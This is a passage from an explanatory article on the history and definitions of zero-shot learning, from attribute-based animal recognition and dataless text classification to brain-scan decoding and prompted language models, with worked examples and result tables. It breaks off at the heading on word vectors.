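# Zero-Shot Learning, from Attribute-Based Classification to Prompted Language Models

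## What "zero-shot" means

A machine-learning model works "zero-shot" when it handles something for which it received no labelled examples. This may be a category of object, a test dataset or a kind of task. Since about 2020, the word has also described a way of prompting a language model. The name plays on one-shot learning, an older research problem in which a model learns a category from a single example. The first formal definitions of zero-shot learning date from 2008 and 2009. A model without examples still needs other information, which may come from a list of properties, a sentence, an instruction or extensive earlier training on other material. Judging a claim of zero-shot performance therefore requires knowing what the testers withheld and what the model had instead.

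### Learning from labelled examples

Classification means "assigning a category to an input" (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In supervised classification, the ordinary method, people collect inputs and give each one a label, which is its correct category. An input together with its label is a labelled example. Developers divide the examples into a training set and a test set. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's answers match the labels in the training set as closely as possible. The test set isn't used in training, so accuracy on it estimates how well the model will do on new inputs.

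Film reviews make a convenient case. The IMDB dataset, which the course notes *Binary Text Classification with Latent Semantic Analysis* take as their example, pairs the text of each review with the label "positive" or "negative". A classifier does arithmetic, so the text must first become a list of numbers, its features. Suppose the features simply count how often the words "great", "dull" and "plot" occur. A linear classifier then holds one list of weights, a weight vector, for each class. To score a class, it multiplies each feature by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

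score of class c = w_c · x + b_c

Suppose training has produced the weights (2, −1, 0) for "positive" and (−1, 2, 0) for "negative", with both constants at zero. A review that uses "great" twice, "dull" once and "plot" not at all has the features (2, 1, 0). It scores 3 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", so the classifier labels it "positive".

Image classification works the same way. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A linear classifier on the raw pixels is a grid of weights with 3,072 columns and ten rows, one row per class. All of this depends on a condition that the slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a computer vision course, mention in parentheses: "assume given a set of possible labels".

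The ten classes in CIFAR-10 include horse but not zebra, so a classifier trained on them has no output for zebra and cannot give that answer. Adding an output would not help, because the usual training method raises the score of each image's own label and lowers the scores of all the others. With no images labelled "zebra", training would only ever lower the zebra score. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) gives the example of a classifier trained only on horses and television monitors, which will label most zebras as horses and most laptops as monitors.

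### The zebra, or side information

A short description can help a person recognize an animal they have never seen. *ZEST* (2020) gives the example of someone who has seen horses but never a zebra, and who reads that a zebra has hooves, a mane, a tail, pointed ears, and white and black stripes. Everything except the stripes fits a horse, so the person looks for a horse-like animal with stripes. *Hierarchical Prototype Learning for Zero-Shot Recognition* (2019) adds that the person must already know what a horse is and what stripes look like. The description only recombines things learned from other animals, so it would be useless to someone who had learned none of them.

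Side information is whatever describes a class or task in place of examples. *Recognition of Unseen Bird Species by Learning from Field Guides* (2022) formally defines the zero-shot problem. Classes are divided into seen and unseen, with no overlap. Every class y has side information s_y, such as a text, a list of properties or a gene sequence, but only the seen classes have labelled training pairs (x, y). Developers must use the pairs and the side information to build a classifier that recognises inputs from the unseen classes.

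One popular form of side information is the attribute, which Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, define as a shared and nameable visual property. The list of attribute values for one class is its signature. Here are five signatures, with 1 for a property that the animal has and −1 for one that it lacks:

| Class | Hooves | Mane | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (seen) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
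| Cow (seen) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lion (seen) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Tiger (seen) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Zebra (unseen) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Labelled photographs of the four seen animals can train a model to estimate each property separately. (Horses and tigers alone would not be enough, because horses have hooves but no stripes and tigers have stripes but no hooves, so the model could not learn to tell the two properties apart.) Suppose that, for a photograph of a zebra, the model estimates 0.8 for hooves, 0.6 for mane and 0.9 for stripes. Multiplying these estimates by the corresponding values in each animal's signature and adding the products gives 0.5 for horse, −0.7 for cow, −1.1 for lion, −0.5 for tiger and 2.3 for zebra. Zebra scores highest, so the photograph is classified correctly even though the training set contained no zebras.

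A number of this kind, which measures how well an input fits a class description, is a compatibility score. Xian and colleagues write a common version of it as

F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

where θ(x) is the list of features for the image, φ(y) is the signature of the class, and W is a grid of weights that training fits on seen classes only. The product Wφ(y) is itself a list of weights, one for each image feature. In other words, it is the row that the ordinary linear classifier lacked for the zebra, computed from the zebra's description.

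The choice of candidate answers also matters. In the toy case of horses and monitors, if the only permitted answers at test time are "zebra" and "laptop", renaming the old classifier's two outputs solves the problem, and the classifier never has to combine a horse's shape with stripes. Generalized zero-shot learning removes this shortcut by making seen and unseen classes compete for every image, so "horse" becomes a possible wrong answer.

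### Embeddings, pretraining and prompts

Most recent systems use embeddings instead of hand-made signatures. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents an image, a text or a class so that related items lie close together. The part of the model that produces it is called an encoder. If one encoder handles photographs and another handles text, and photographs of zebras land near the sentence "a photo of a zebra", then the embedding of that sentence can serve as the weight vector for the class. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe the text encoder of their image model, CLIP, as generating the weights of a linear classifier from words.

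Pretraining is training on a large, general collection of data before anyone has chosen a particular task. It usually needs no hand-made labels, because the data supply the answers. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text; an image model might fill in a blank patch of a picture or match pictures to their captions. Afterwards, developers can fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training on labelled examples of one task, or leave its weights unchanged. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, remark that prediction with no labelled data looks impossible at first. They explain that it can work because each training image came with a second view of the same thing, such as a caption, and people can rewrite each label as a caption.

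That rewritten label is a prompt, text that specifies what the user wants from the model. A CLIP prompt describes a class, while a language model's prompt can contain an instruction, the input and sometimes a few solved examples. Mehta and Harchaoui warn that "prompting" means different things in the two settings.

### Four things that testers withhold

In computer vision, "zero-shot" usually refers to unseen classes, as Radford and colleagues acknowledge. In the standard example, the model had no labelled zebras in its training data, though it may well have had labelled horses from the same collection, with the same task of naming the animal.

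Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" more broadly, to mean testing on new datasets rather than new classes. CLIP was not trained on the labelled images of the datasets it was tested on, but nothing kept the classes themselves out of pretraining, and captioned pictures from the internet include plenty of cats and dogs. They treat an unseen dataset as a stand-in for an unseen task, and admit that it is sometimes a poor one. A collection of house numbers from Google Street View plausibly measures the task of transcribing street numbers, but it is unclear what real task CIFAR-10 measures. On a dataset like CIFAR-10, the test mostly shows whether the model works on a different kind of picture.

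Zero-shot transfer, in this broad usage, means applying a pretrained model to a dataset or task with no further training on it. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (2024) uses the phrase more narrowly, for applying a model fine-tuned on one dataset to another, related one. It uses "zero-shot generalization" for applying a model with only general pretraining to a new task. The difference is large in practice, because a fine-tuned fact-checker has already been trained to check facts.

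A stricter definition of zero-shot also rules out training on the task. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) require "no task-specific training and examples". Their model learns only to predict a video frame from an earlier frame and a tenth of the later one. To find an object's outline, a short program shifts one small patch of the object in an imagined next frame and checks which other pixels the model predicts will move with it. The model was never trained on outlines, though the people who wrote the program knew what an outline was. Aw and colleagues accept this, arguing that any system needs some instruction about what the task is, and that instructions are different from examples.

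They also object to how researchers apply the word to language models. Such models train on so much text that many supposedly new tasks fall between things already in the training data, so it is unclear what counts as zero-shot. The objection is fair, but it is a matter of degree. A model trained only to predict how things move in video has also had practice at something close to a test about which pixels move together.

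In work on language models, "zero-shot" often describes only the prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept GPT-3's weights fixed and varied the number of demonstrations, or solved examples of the task, in the prompt. A few-shot prompt typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations, a one-shot prompt held one, and a zero-shot prompt held an instruction but no demonstrations. For example, "Translate English to French" followed by "cheese" is a zero-shot prompt, and adding a line that translates "sea otter" as "loutre de mer" makes it one-shot. The pretraining text may have contained any amount of French translation, and Brown and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from training. They also avoid calling the whole approach "zero-shot transfer", since a model with frozen weights may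 still receive demonstrations.

An instruction without examples can be hard to follow for reasons that have little to do with ability. For example, Brown and colleagues point out that a person asked for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash would be unsure which columns to include. A demonstration would show them the format.

### One test of film reviews, five models

Suppose a tester wants to sort a thousand film reviews into positive, negative and mixed. Each prompt follows a pattern from *ZeroGen* (2022), with the text of the review followed by the words "The sentiment of the movie review is". The tester compares the probabilities that a language model gives to "positive", "negative" and "mixed" as the next word. This prompt implies the task without stating it as an instruction, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) counts implied tasks as zero-shot too.

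The model's training history can differ even when the reviews and the prompt pattern are the same. The table's class, dataset and task columns are about labelled examples in training, and the last column is about the prompt.

| What the model had | Class | Dataset | Task | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pretraining only | withheld | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| Fine-tuning on kitchenware reviews with the same three labels | given | withheld | given | withheld |
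| Fine-tuning on the website's positive and negative reviews | withheld for "mixed" | given | given | withheld |
| Fine-tuning on the website's reviews of all three kinds | given | given | given | withheld |
| General pretraining only, with six sorted kitchenware reviews in the prompt | withheld | withheld | withheld | given |

Under the prompt-based definition, the model trained on the website's own reviews of all three kinds is zero-shot, even though it learned the task through ordinary supervised learning. The model with six kitchenware reviews in its prompt is not zero-shot, even though its weights were never adjusted to sort reviews. A researcher who defines zero-shot by training would reverse both classifications. The model fine-tuned on kitchenware reviews is an example of zero-shot transfer in the narrow usage, but a researcher who defines zero-shot by whether the task is new would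 call it ordinary supervised learning.

The model with general pretraining alone is the hardest case to confirm as zero-shot, because text from the web includes film reviews with star ratings printed beside them. A review that ends "four stars out of five" is very nearly a labelled example, even though nobody collected it as one. The website's thousand test reviews may also be in the training data, ratings included. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in the training data. Where it occurs, the tester has withheld less than the table indicates.

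## Descriptions in place of examples, 2008 to 2009

The idea of learning from a description is a little older than the name "zero-shot". In a 2006 talk, *Generalizing to a zero-data task*, Larochelle, Bengio and Courville defined a zero-data task as one with no training data. They proposed using descriptions of the tasks, fixed in advance, and data from related tasks instead. *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) gave a general formal version, in which a model must handle classes or tasks that it knows only from a description.

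### Zero-data learning

In this notation z is a task, d(z) is the list of numbers that describes it, x is an input, and y is the correct output for that input on that task. Recognising a class is one kind of task, in which y is 1 if an image shows, for example, a letter B and 0 if it does not. The other main example came from drug discovery, where z is a protein involved in a disease, x is a molecule, and y records whether the molecule acts on the protein. One molecule may act on several proteins, so the proteins could not be treated as categories of molecule. The definition therefore covered tasks as well as classes from the beginning, and CLIP's developers appealed to it in 2021 when they tested their model on whole new datasets.

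Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2007), in the slides *Generalization to a zero-data task*, set out two ways of using the description. In the input-space view, the description becomes part of the input. Each training pair turns into a longer input [x, d(z)] with the same answer y, and an ordinary learning method trains on the longer inputs. The prediction for a new task is then

f*([x, d(z_new)])

where f* is the trained model. A plain linear model will not work here. Its score for the joined list has the form u·x + v·d(z), so for any one image the scores of two classes differ by v·(d(z₁) − d(z₂)). That difference doesn't depend on the image, and every image would get the same label. Larochelle and colleagues used support vector machines (SVMs) instead, a standard kind of classifier, in versions that respond to combinations of the numbers in x and d(z).

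In the model-space view, the description generates the classifier:

f_z(x) = g_d(z)(x)

The 2006 talk described this as getting a classifier for a new task "by predicting it." In the simplest case the classifier is f_z(x) = d(z)ᵀ A x, where A is a matrix of weights fitted on the training tasks. This is the compatibility score from the zebra example, with d(z) in place of the signature. The input-space view is the special case in which g makes no distinction between the numbers in x and those in d(z).

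The first experiments used characters from licence plates, and the description of each character was a tiny picture of it, 7 by 5 pixels. In the 2007 version, Larochelle and colleagues set aside six randomly chosen characters, trained the model on between 4 and 38 others, and tested it on telling apart each of the 15 pairs of new characters. In the 2006 version, which also used pairs, the plotted error rates are below 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that predicts the average image of a class from its description did better with few training classes, while a model trained directly to separate the classes did better with many. Adding classes did not always reduce the error.

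These results should be discounted somewhat, because a small picture of a letter is already close to an example of it. According to the 2007 slides, zero-data learning is the same problem as one-shot learning if d(z) is a sample from the class. The model had an idealised drawing of the character but no photographs of it. Choosing between two new characters is also an easy test. Larochelle and colleagues ran a harder one, which researchers later called generalized zero-shot learning, in which the model could also answer with a training class. Larochelle and colleagues plotted the errors from this test on a scale from 20% to 100%.

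The drug experiment is a better test of the idea, since nobody would mistake a description of a protein for a molecule that acts on it. There were data for seven proteins. The researchers trained on six, ranked the candidate molecules for the seventh, and repeated this for each protein in turn. Their measure is higher when the active molecules come early in the ranking. A random order scores 1 on average, and the proteins used in training usually scored above 2.1. The 2007 results with one of their two encodings of the molecules were:

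| Held-out protein | Linear model (model-space) | SVM, Gaussian version (input-space) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| D | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| F | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| H | 1.59 | 0.79 |
| I | 1.45 | 1.24 |
| S | 1.61 | 0.73 |
| U | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The linear model beat a random order on five of the seven proteins and the SVM did so on two, though the SVM did far better on protein A. With the other encoding, the linear model again succeeded on five, but F replaced S among them. Such unstable results are unsurprising because the model saw only six protein descriptions, however many molecules the chemists had tested, so it had only six cases from which to learn how a description relates to the answer. The 2006 slide on what the descriptions contained has only the words "TOP SECRET !", so an outsider cannot judge what was used in place of the missing data.

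### Sorting texts by the names of the categories

Larochelle and colleagues still needed training tasks. At the same 2008 conference, Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, did without them. An ordinary text classifier treats a label as an arbitrary code, they observed, although a person can decide whether a post belongs in a Macintosh group or an electronics group from the names alone. They called their alternative dataless classification. It turns both the text t and the name l_i of each category into lists of numbers, and chooses the category whose name lies nearest:

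prediction = the i for which ‖φ(l_i) − φ(t)‖ is smallest

If φ, the method that produces the numbers, just counts words, the classifier can recognise a post about baseball only when the post contains a word from the label. Chang and colleagues therefore used Explicit Semantic Analysis, an existing method that gives a text one number for every article in Wikipedia. The number is high when the words of the text are prominent in that article. A post about pitchers and home runs can then be close to the label "baseball" without sharing a word with it, because both have high numbers for the same articles.

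They tested the method on choices between two categories, with ten pairs from a collection of newsgroup posts and twenty from Yahoo! Answers. The comparison was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method, trained on labelled posts. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Method | Newsgroups | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Label names only, word counts | 65.73 | 66.79 |
| Label names only, Wikipedia numbers | 85.29 | 88.62 |
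| Naive Bayes, 10 labelled examples | 71.71 | 84.34 |
| Naive Bayes, 100 labelled examples | 92.41 | 94.37 |
| Label names plus unlabelled documents | 92.70 | 95.30 |

The last row uses co-training. The label names serve as the first training documents for two classifiers, one working on words and the other on the Wikipedia numbers. When both are confident about an unlabelled document, it joins the training set with the labels they gave it, and the cycle repeats until there are no more documents to add. Unlike the other versions, this one could use the texts of the collection, though not their labels. Song and Roth (2014) later found, in *On Dataless Hierarchical Text Classification*, that a similar procedure could compete with supervised classifiers trained on thousands of labelled examples.

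Chang and colleagues used distances to argue that a label name alone can be enough to classify a document. They assumed that each category has an ideal document, and that every real document is closer to its own category's ideal than to any other by a margin of at least γ. The label name approximates the ideal document and lies at most η away from it. Replacing the ideals with names can therefore increase the distance to the right category by up to η and reduce the distance to a wrong one by up to η. The nearest name is still the right one if 2η is no more than γ, so rough names are good enough for categories that lie far apart.

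Most of their pairs were far apart, such as baseball and politics. They expected the method to struggle to separate Christianity from religion in general, because the words that best distinguished those two newsgroups included "nntp" (a protocol for distributing posts) and "rutgers", which no encyclopaedia would connect with either label. The researchers also edited the names by hand, changing "Mac" to "macintosh apple" and adding "discount" to "for sale". The changes were small, but the label was the classifier's only information about the class, and people who had seen the newsgroups chose the wording.

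The dataless classifier was not trained on any one collection of texts, so it could not overfit to one, which helped when the source of the texts changed. Chang and colleagues compared it with a word-counting classifier on telling baseball from hockey. The word-counting classifier scored 97% when trained and tested on newsgroup posts, but 60% when trained on Yahoo! Answers and tested on the newsgroups. The dataless classifier scored at least 94% on both collections.

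### Semantic output codes

The term "zero-shot learning" first appeared in 2009, in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, by Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues. They aimed to read words from brain activity. Recording a person's brain for every English word is infeasible, so a useful decoder has to recognise words it has no recordings for. Speech recognition systems had solved a similar problem by learning a few dozen sounds, called phonemes, and looking up in a dictionary how they make up each word. Palatucci and colleagues wanted a similar set of building blocks for the meanings of words.

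Their classifier H consists of two steps, one after the other:

H(x) = L(S(x))

S turns the input into a list of predicted properties, and L picks the class whose true properties best match the list. The true properties come from a knowledge base, a table that pairs each class y with its signature f. Their example has five yes-or-no questions about animals (furry, has a tail, breathes underwater, carnivorous, slow-moving), and the signature of a dog is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). To train S, the researchers replace each training example's label with that label's signature and fit a model that predicts the signature from the input. Because nothing in S is specific to a class, a new class needs only a row in the table, and the table can cover many more classes than the training examples do.

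Palatucci and colleagues also asked when such a classifier is sure to work. They assumed that every property is binary, that S consists of a separate linear classifier for each property, and that L picks the signature with the fewest mismatches. S can make a few mistakes without changing the result if the signatures differ from one another in many places, because its prediction is still nearest to the right class.

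Let q be the predicted list of properties, and let R_q(τ) be the probability that a class drawn at random differs from q in at most τ places. With n classes in the table, the probability that at least one of them comes that close is

G_q(τ) = 1 − (1 − R_q(τ))ⁿ

Choose a small risk γ, and let τ_max be the largest number of mistakes for which G_q is no more than γ. If S makes at most τ_max mistakes, the nearest class is the right one with probability at least 1 − γ. With p properties, each classifier in S may then be wrong in a fraction τ_max/p of cases. A standard result in learning theory gives the number of training examples that will achieve this with probability 1 − δ, when each input consists of d numbers:

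M ≥ (p/τ_max) · [4 log(2/δ) + 8(d + 1) log(13p/τ_max)]

Multiplying the probabilities together gives the guarantee for a class without examples:

(1 − δ)^p · B · (1 − γ)

Here B is the probability that p classifiers, each wrong in a fraction τ_max/p of cases, make no more than τ_max mistakes between them.

With 1,000 classes, 100 properties and signatures assigned by coin flips, for example, two classes differ in about 50 places. For γ = 1%, τ_max is 28, so each property classifier can be wrong 28% of the time. However, B is only about 55%, because the formula sets the average number of mistakes equal to the maximum allowed. With δ = 0.01%, the whole guarantee is about 54%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the classes. The formula also requires more than 50,000 training examples when each input has 500 numbers, as in the brain study below, which had only 58 examples.

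The assumptions that Palatucci and colleagues make are also restrictive. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues, 2022) lists three. The first is that a model can learn each property independently, although real properties tend to occur together. The second is that each class has a single fixed signature, so every dog must have a tail. The third is that the classes in the table are drawn from one distribution, whereas in practice developers decide beforehand which classes are seen and which are unseen.

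Mazzetto and colleagues use a small example to show how much can depend on the way properties combine. Two classes have two properties, and each property occurs in half the members of each class. If members of one class have both properties or neither, while members of the other have exactly one, counting the properties separates the classes perfectly. If members of both classes have both or neither, no rule can do better than guessing. The table of classes and properties is identical in both cases, so even flawless detectors of every property would not solve the problem. Their analysis therefore computes the smallest error that any method can guarantee from the table alone.

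### Reading unseen words from brain scans

The recordings came from Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*. The researchers scanned nine people as they looked at 60 nouns, each with a small line drawing, and thought about the object's properties. The nouns came from 12 categories of five words each; the animals, for example, were bear, dog, cat, cow and horse. The researchers averaged six scans for each word and person. Each scan measured activity at about 20,000 points in the brain, and Palatucci and colleagues kept 500 of them.

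They compared two kinds of side information. The first was how often each noun occurs near each of the 5,000 most common words in a trillion-word text collection. The second was answers from people paid online to rate each noun from 1 to 5 on 218 questions, such as "is it manmade?" and "can you hold it?" S was a linear regression from the 500 points to these features, and L chose the word whose features were closest to the prediction.

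In the main test, they left out two words, trained on the other 58, and had the classifier choose which of the two words each left-out scan belonged to. They repeated this for all 1,770 pairs. Averaged over the nine participants, the classifier was right 80.9% of the time with the human answers and 69.7% with the text statistics, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy with the human answers ranged from 71.9% to 90.3% across participants.

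Leaving a word out of training is a weaker test when related words stay in. A model tested on "bear" had already trained on scans for dog, cat, cow and horse. Mitchell and colleagues had measured this effect on the same recordings, using a model that does the reverse and predicts the scan from the word. It matched two left-out words to their scans with 77% accuracy. When the researchers also removed every other word in the two categories from training, accuracy fell to 70%. For two words from the same category, such as celery and corn, it was 62%. Some of what the model learned carried over to new categories, but much of the rest of its accuracy came from distinguishing between categories.

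Palatucci and colleagues then tried to pick one word out of many. With all 60 nouns as candidates, including the 59 from training, the classifier with human answers ranked the correct word first in 12 of 540 attempts, where chance would give 9. With 941 candidates it succeeded 26 times, where chance would give fewer than one. The short list was probably harder because the correct word had to compete with the training words, and the researchers note that the model is biased towards those. The long list seems to have left them out. For a scan of "bear", the classifier's five best guesses from that list were bear, fox, wolf, yak and gorilla, with none of the four animals from training among them.

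Modern brain decoders, which turn scans into pictures or sentences, have the same weakness. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) found that the features one such decoder predicted from a scan almost never matched the right new image better than they matched all 8,859 training images. Bosch, Anthes and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation*, removed every scan of a zebra picture from the training data of a decoder built on a language model. When asked for a caption, the decoder would describe a zebra as a horse or a giraffe. Given a choice of zebra, surfer or airplane, it picked zebra every time it gave a valid answer. The language model had presumably been trained on a lot of text about zebras, so only this one person's brain responses to them were missing. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept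 Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, withheld whole categories, such as animals, from one person's data but kept them in other people's. One widely used decoder then recovered objects in the missing category only 22% as often as before.

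## Recognising animals from lists of attributes, 2009 to 2014

While Palatucci and colleagues were decoding brain scans, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) applied a similar idea to photographs in *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*. To recognise an animal without any training images of it, their method also predicted the animal's properties first and then looked for the class whose listed properties matched. The photographs they published with the method became a standard test for zero-shot methods.

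### Fifty animals and a table from 1991

The Animals with Attributes collection contains 30,475 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and a table with 85 attribute values for each kind. In the standard test, developers train on about 24,700 photographs of 40 kinds and test on about 6,200 photographs of the other ten.

The table of animals and attributes goes back to a 1991 paper in *Cognitive Science* by Osherson and colleagues, according to *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the download page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. Ten students judged which attributes go with which animals, and each value in the table is an average of their votes. A simpler version reduces the averages to yes or no. Lampert and colleagues collected the photographs much later, to match the animals already in the table.

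The students were describing animals rather than pictures, so the list includes properties that a photograph may not show, such as whether an animal hibernates. The photographs were not labelled with attributes individually. Each one inherits the signature of its class, so a picture of a whale's tail is a training example for every attribute that whales have. For the ten test animals, 850 numbers from the table replace labelled photographs.

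### Direct and indirect attribute prediction

Direct attribute prediction starts with a separate classifier, or detector, for each attribute. The detector for "stripes" trains on photographs of the 40 seen animals, some striped and some not, and learns to give the probability that a new photograph shows a striped animal. Each unseen class z then gets the score

score(z) = ∏ₘ p(aₘᶻ | x) / p(aₘᶻ)

Here aₘᶻ is the value of attribute m in the signature of z, and p(aₘᶻ | x) is the probability of that value given the image x. The prior, p(aₘᶻ), is how common the value is among animals in general. The method multiplies the fractions for all the attributes (∏) and predicts the class with the largest product.

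Suppose a photograph gets a probability of 0.8 for stripes and 0.7 for hooves, and both priors are 0.5. A zebra has both attributes, so it scores (0.8/0.5) × (0.7/0.5) = 2.24. A horse has hooves but no stripes, so its first fraction uses the probability of no stripes, 0.2, and it scores (0.2/0.5) × (0.7/0.5) = 0.56.

The priors stop common attributes from counting for too much. If nine in ten animals have a tail, a probability of 0.9 for "tail" is what one would expect for any photograph, so the fraction is 0.9/0.9 = 1. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if all classes are equally likely beforehand, each class has exactly one signature, and the attributes are independent.

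Lampert and colleagues also proposed an indirect version, which has no attribute detectors. It trains an ordinary classifier to tell the seen animals apart and works out the attributes from that classifier's answers:

p(aₘ = 1 | x) = Σₖ p(yₖ | x) · aₘ(yₖ)

The sum runs over the seen classes yₖ, and aₘ(yₖ) is 1 if class yₖ has attribute m and 0 otherwise. If the classifier gives a photograph 0.6 for horse and 0.4 for tiger, "hooves" gets 0.6 and "stripes" gets 0.4. The second step is the same as in the direct version. Adding an attribute to the table requires no new training, but the indirect version can describe a new animal only as a mixture of the seen classes. If horse and tiger were the only seen classes, the probabilities of hooves and stripes would always add up to one, so no photograph could score highly on both.

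The direct version was 40.5% accurate on the ten test animals, compared with 10% for guessing. It became the usual baseline for later work, and researchers soon found two faults in it.

### Overlapping attributes and unreliable detectors

The first fault of direct attribute prediction is that it assumes attributes are independent. Nearly every farm animal is terrestrial, so for a photograph of a farm animal the attribute "terrestrial" adds almost no information, but the method counts it anyway. Suppose that 30% of animals live on farms and 60% are terrestrial, including every farm animal, and that a photograph gets probabilities of 0.9 for "farm" and 0.96 for "terrestrial". The correct factor for the pair is 0.9/0.3 = 3, but the method also multiplies by 0.96/0.6 = 1.6, giving 4.8.

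Akata, Perronnin and colleagues, in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, tested how much the attributes overlap by compressing the 85 values for each animal into 25. This lowered the accuracy of their own classifier by less than two percentage points with a small set of image features, and by about three and a half points with a larger set. Some overlap is unavoidable, because 85 attributes describing only 50 animals can vary in at most 50 independent ways.

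The second fault is that the formula uses every detector's output without accounting for how accurate the detector is. Akata and colleagues measured how often a photograph with an attribute gets a higher detector score than one without it. Guessing would give 50%. On the ten test animals, the detectors in direct attribute prediction averaged 72.7%. In Akata and colleagues' own classifier, the figure was above 90% for "lives in ocean" and "is quadrupedal" and below 50% for "hibernates" and "is weak".

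A single bad detector can decide the result. Suppose the zebra example also includes a mane, again with a prior of 0.5, but the zebra is facing away and the detector for "mane" returns 0.02. The zebra's score falls from 2.24 to 0.09. A cow, which has hooves but neither stripes nor a mane, scores higher, at 0.4 × 1.4 × 1.96 = 1.10. Adding attribute scores instead of multiplying probabilities limits the effect of one bad detector. Rohrbach, Stark and Schiele, in *Evaluating Knowledge Transfer and Zero-Shot Learning in a Large-Scale Setting* (2011), compared the two methods on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The right class was missing from the first five guesses for 80.1% of images with multiplication and 71.6% with addition.

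Jayaraman and Grauman (2014), in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, measured each detector's errors and accounted for them when training random forests, which are collections of decision trees. A decision tree sorts an input by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the value for "grey" is above 0.5. For each unseen class, they trained 100 trees to separate its signature from those of the other unseen classes, without using any images of these classes.

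A detector for "grey" may miss the grey in a photograph of an elephant. To measure how often detectors make such errors, the researchers held back a fifth of the attribute-labelled photographs of seen classes and tested the detectors on them. If the "grey" detector detects grey in only 60% of grey things, 0.6 of the elephant's signature goes down the "yes" branch of the tree and 0.4 down the "no" branch. For classes that are not grey, the share that goes down the "yes" branch equals the detector's false alarm rate. At every branching point, the training program picks the question that best separates the classes after this splitting. It never picks a useless detector, because one that detects grey equally often in grey things and in others sends the same share of every class down each branch.

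Jayaraman and Grauman compared this method with direct attribute prediction on the animals and on two other collections, one of everyday objects and one of scenes. Accuracy on unseen classes, in percent, was:

| Method | Animals (10 classes) | Objects (12 classes) | Scenes (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 40.5 | 18.1 | 52.5 |
| Forest that takes detectors at face value | 36.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
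| Forest with error rates from seen classes | 43.0 | 26.0 | 56.2 |
| Forest with error rates from the unseen classes | 54.2 | 33.5 | 66.7 |

The gain on the animals is modest. It grew to about eight points when the researchers trained the detectors on only 500 photographs, which made them less reliable. The last row is not a zero-shot result, because it uses labelled photographs of the unseen classes to measure the errors. Its large lead suggests that detectors make different mistakes on new animals than on those they were trained on. Jayaraman and Grauman tried measuring errors on the seen classes that most resembled the unseen ones, but this made almost no difference.

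### Scoring the image and the description together

In direct attribute prediction, nothing in the training rewards choosing the right animal. The detectors learn to predict attributes, and a separate formula turns their outputs into a class. Akata and colleagues replaced the two steps with one in a method called attribute label embedding, or ALE, which they first published in 2013. It uses the compatibility score from the zebra example:

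F(x, y; W) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

W has one weight for every pair of an image feature in θ(x) and an attribute in φ(y), or about 5.6 million weights for 65,536 features and 85 attributes. The score is called bilinear because it is linear in the image features when the class is fixed and linear in the signature when the image is fixed. The product θ(x)ᵀW has 85 entries, one per attribute, so each column of W still works as an attribute detector and differs only in the aim of its training.

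ALE trains W to rank the right class above the wrong ones. For each photograph, the training program draws wrong classes at random until it finds one, ȳ, whose score is not at least 1 below that of the right class y. Then it changes the weights:

W ← W + ηβ θ(x)[φ(y) − φ(ȳ)]ᵀ

Here η is a fixed step size, and β is larger when the program finds ȳ quickly, which is a sign that many wrong classes score too high. The term in square brackets is the difference between the two signatures. If a photograph of a horse scores too high as a cow, the update changes the detector for "mane" but not the ones for "farm" and "terrestrial", because horses and cows share those attributes. The detectors don't have to be right about every attribute, as long as the classes are ranked correctly.

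With the same image features, ALE reached 48.5% accuracy on the ten test animals, compared with 41.0% for Akata and colleagues' version of direct attribute prediction. On 50 unseen bird species, ALE reached 26.9% and direct attribute prediction 12.3%. ALE was no better at detecting attributes, and on the birds it was worse. Part of its lead on the animals came from better side information, because it could use the averages of the students' votes, while direct attribute prediction used only the yes-or-no version of the table. With the yes-or-no version, ALE scored at most 44.8% on the animals, so about half of its lead came from the finer descriptions. It still scored 22.8% on the birds, so most of the gain there came from the method.

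The training goal also mattered. When Akata and colleagues fitted W by squared error, which makes the predicted attributes as close as possible to the signature without comparing classes, accuracy fell to 44.5% on the animals and 21.6% on the birds. Romera-Paredes and Torr nevertheless returned to squared error in 2015 with a much simpler method. Akata and colleagues also tried adding labelled photographs of the test classes. With two to five per class, ALE beat a similar method that had no descriptions. All the methods approached the same accuracy as the number of photographs grew, so the descriptions helped mainly when examples were scarce.

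### Word vectors in place of attributes

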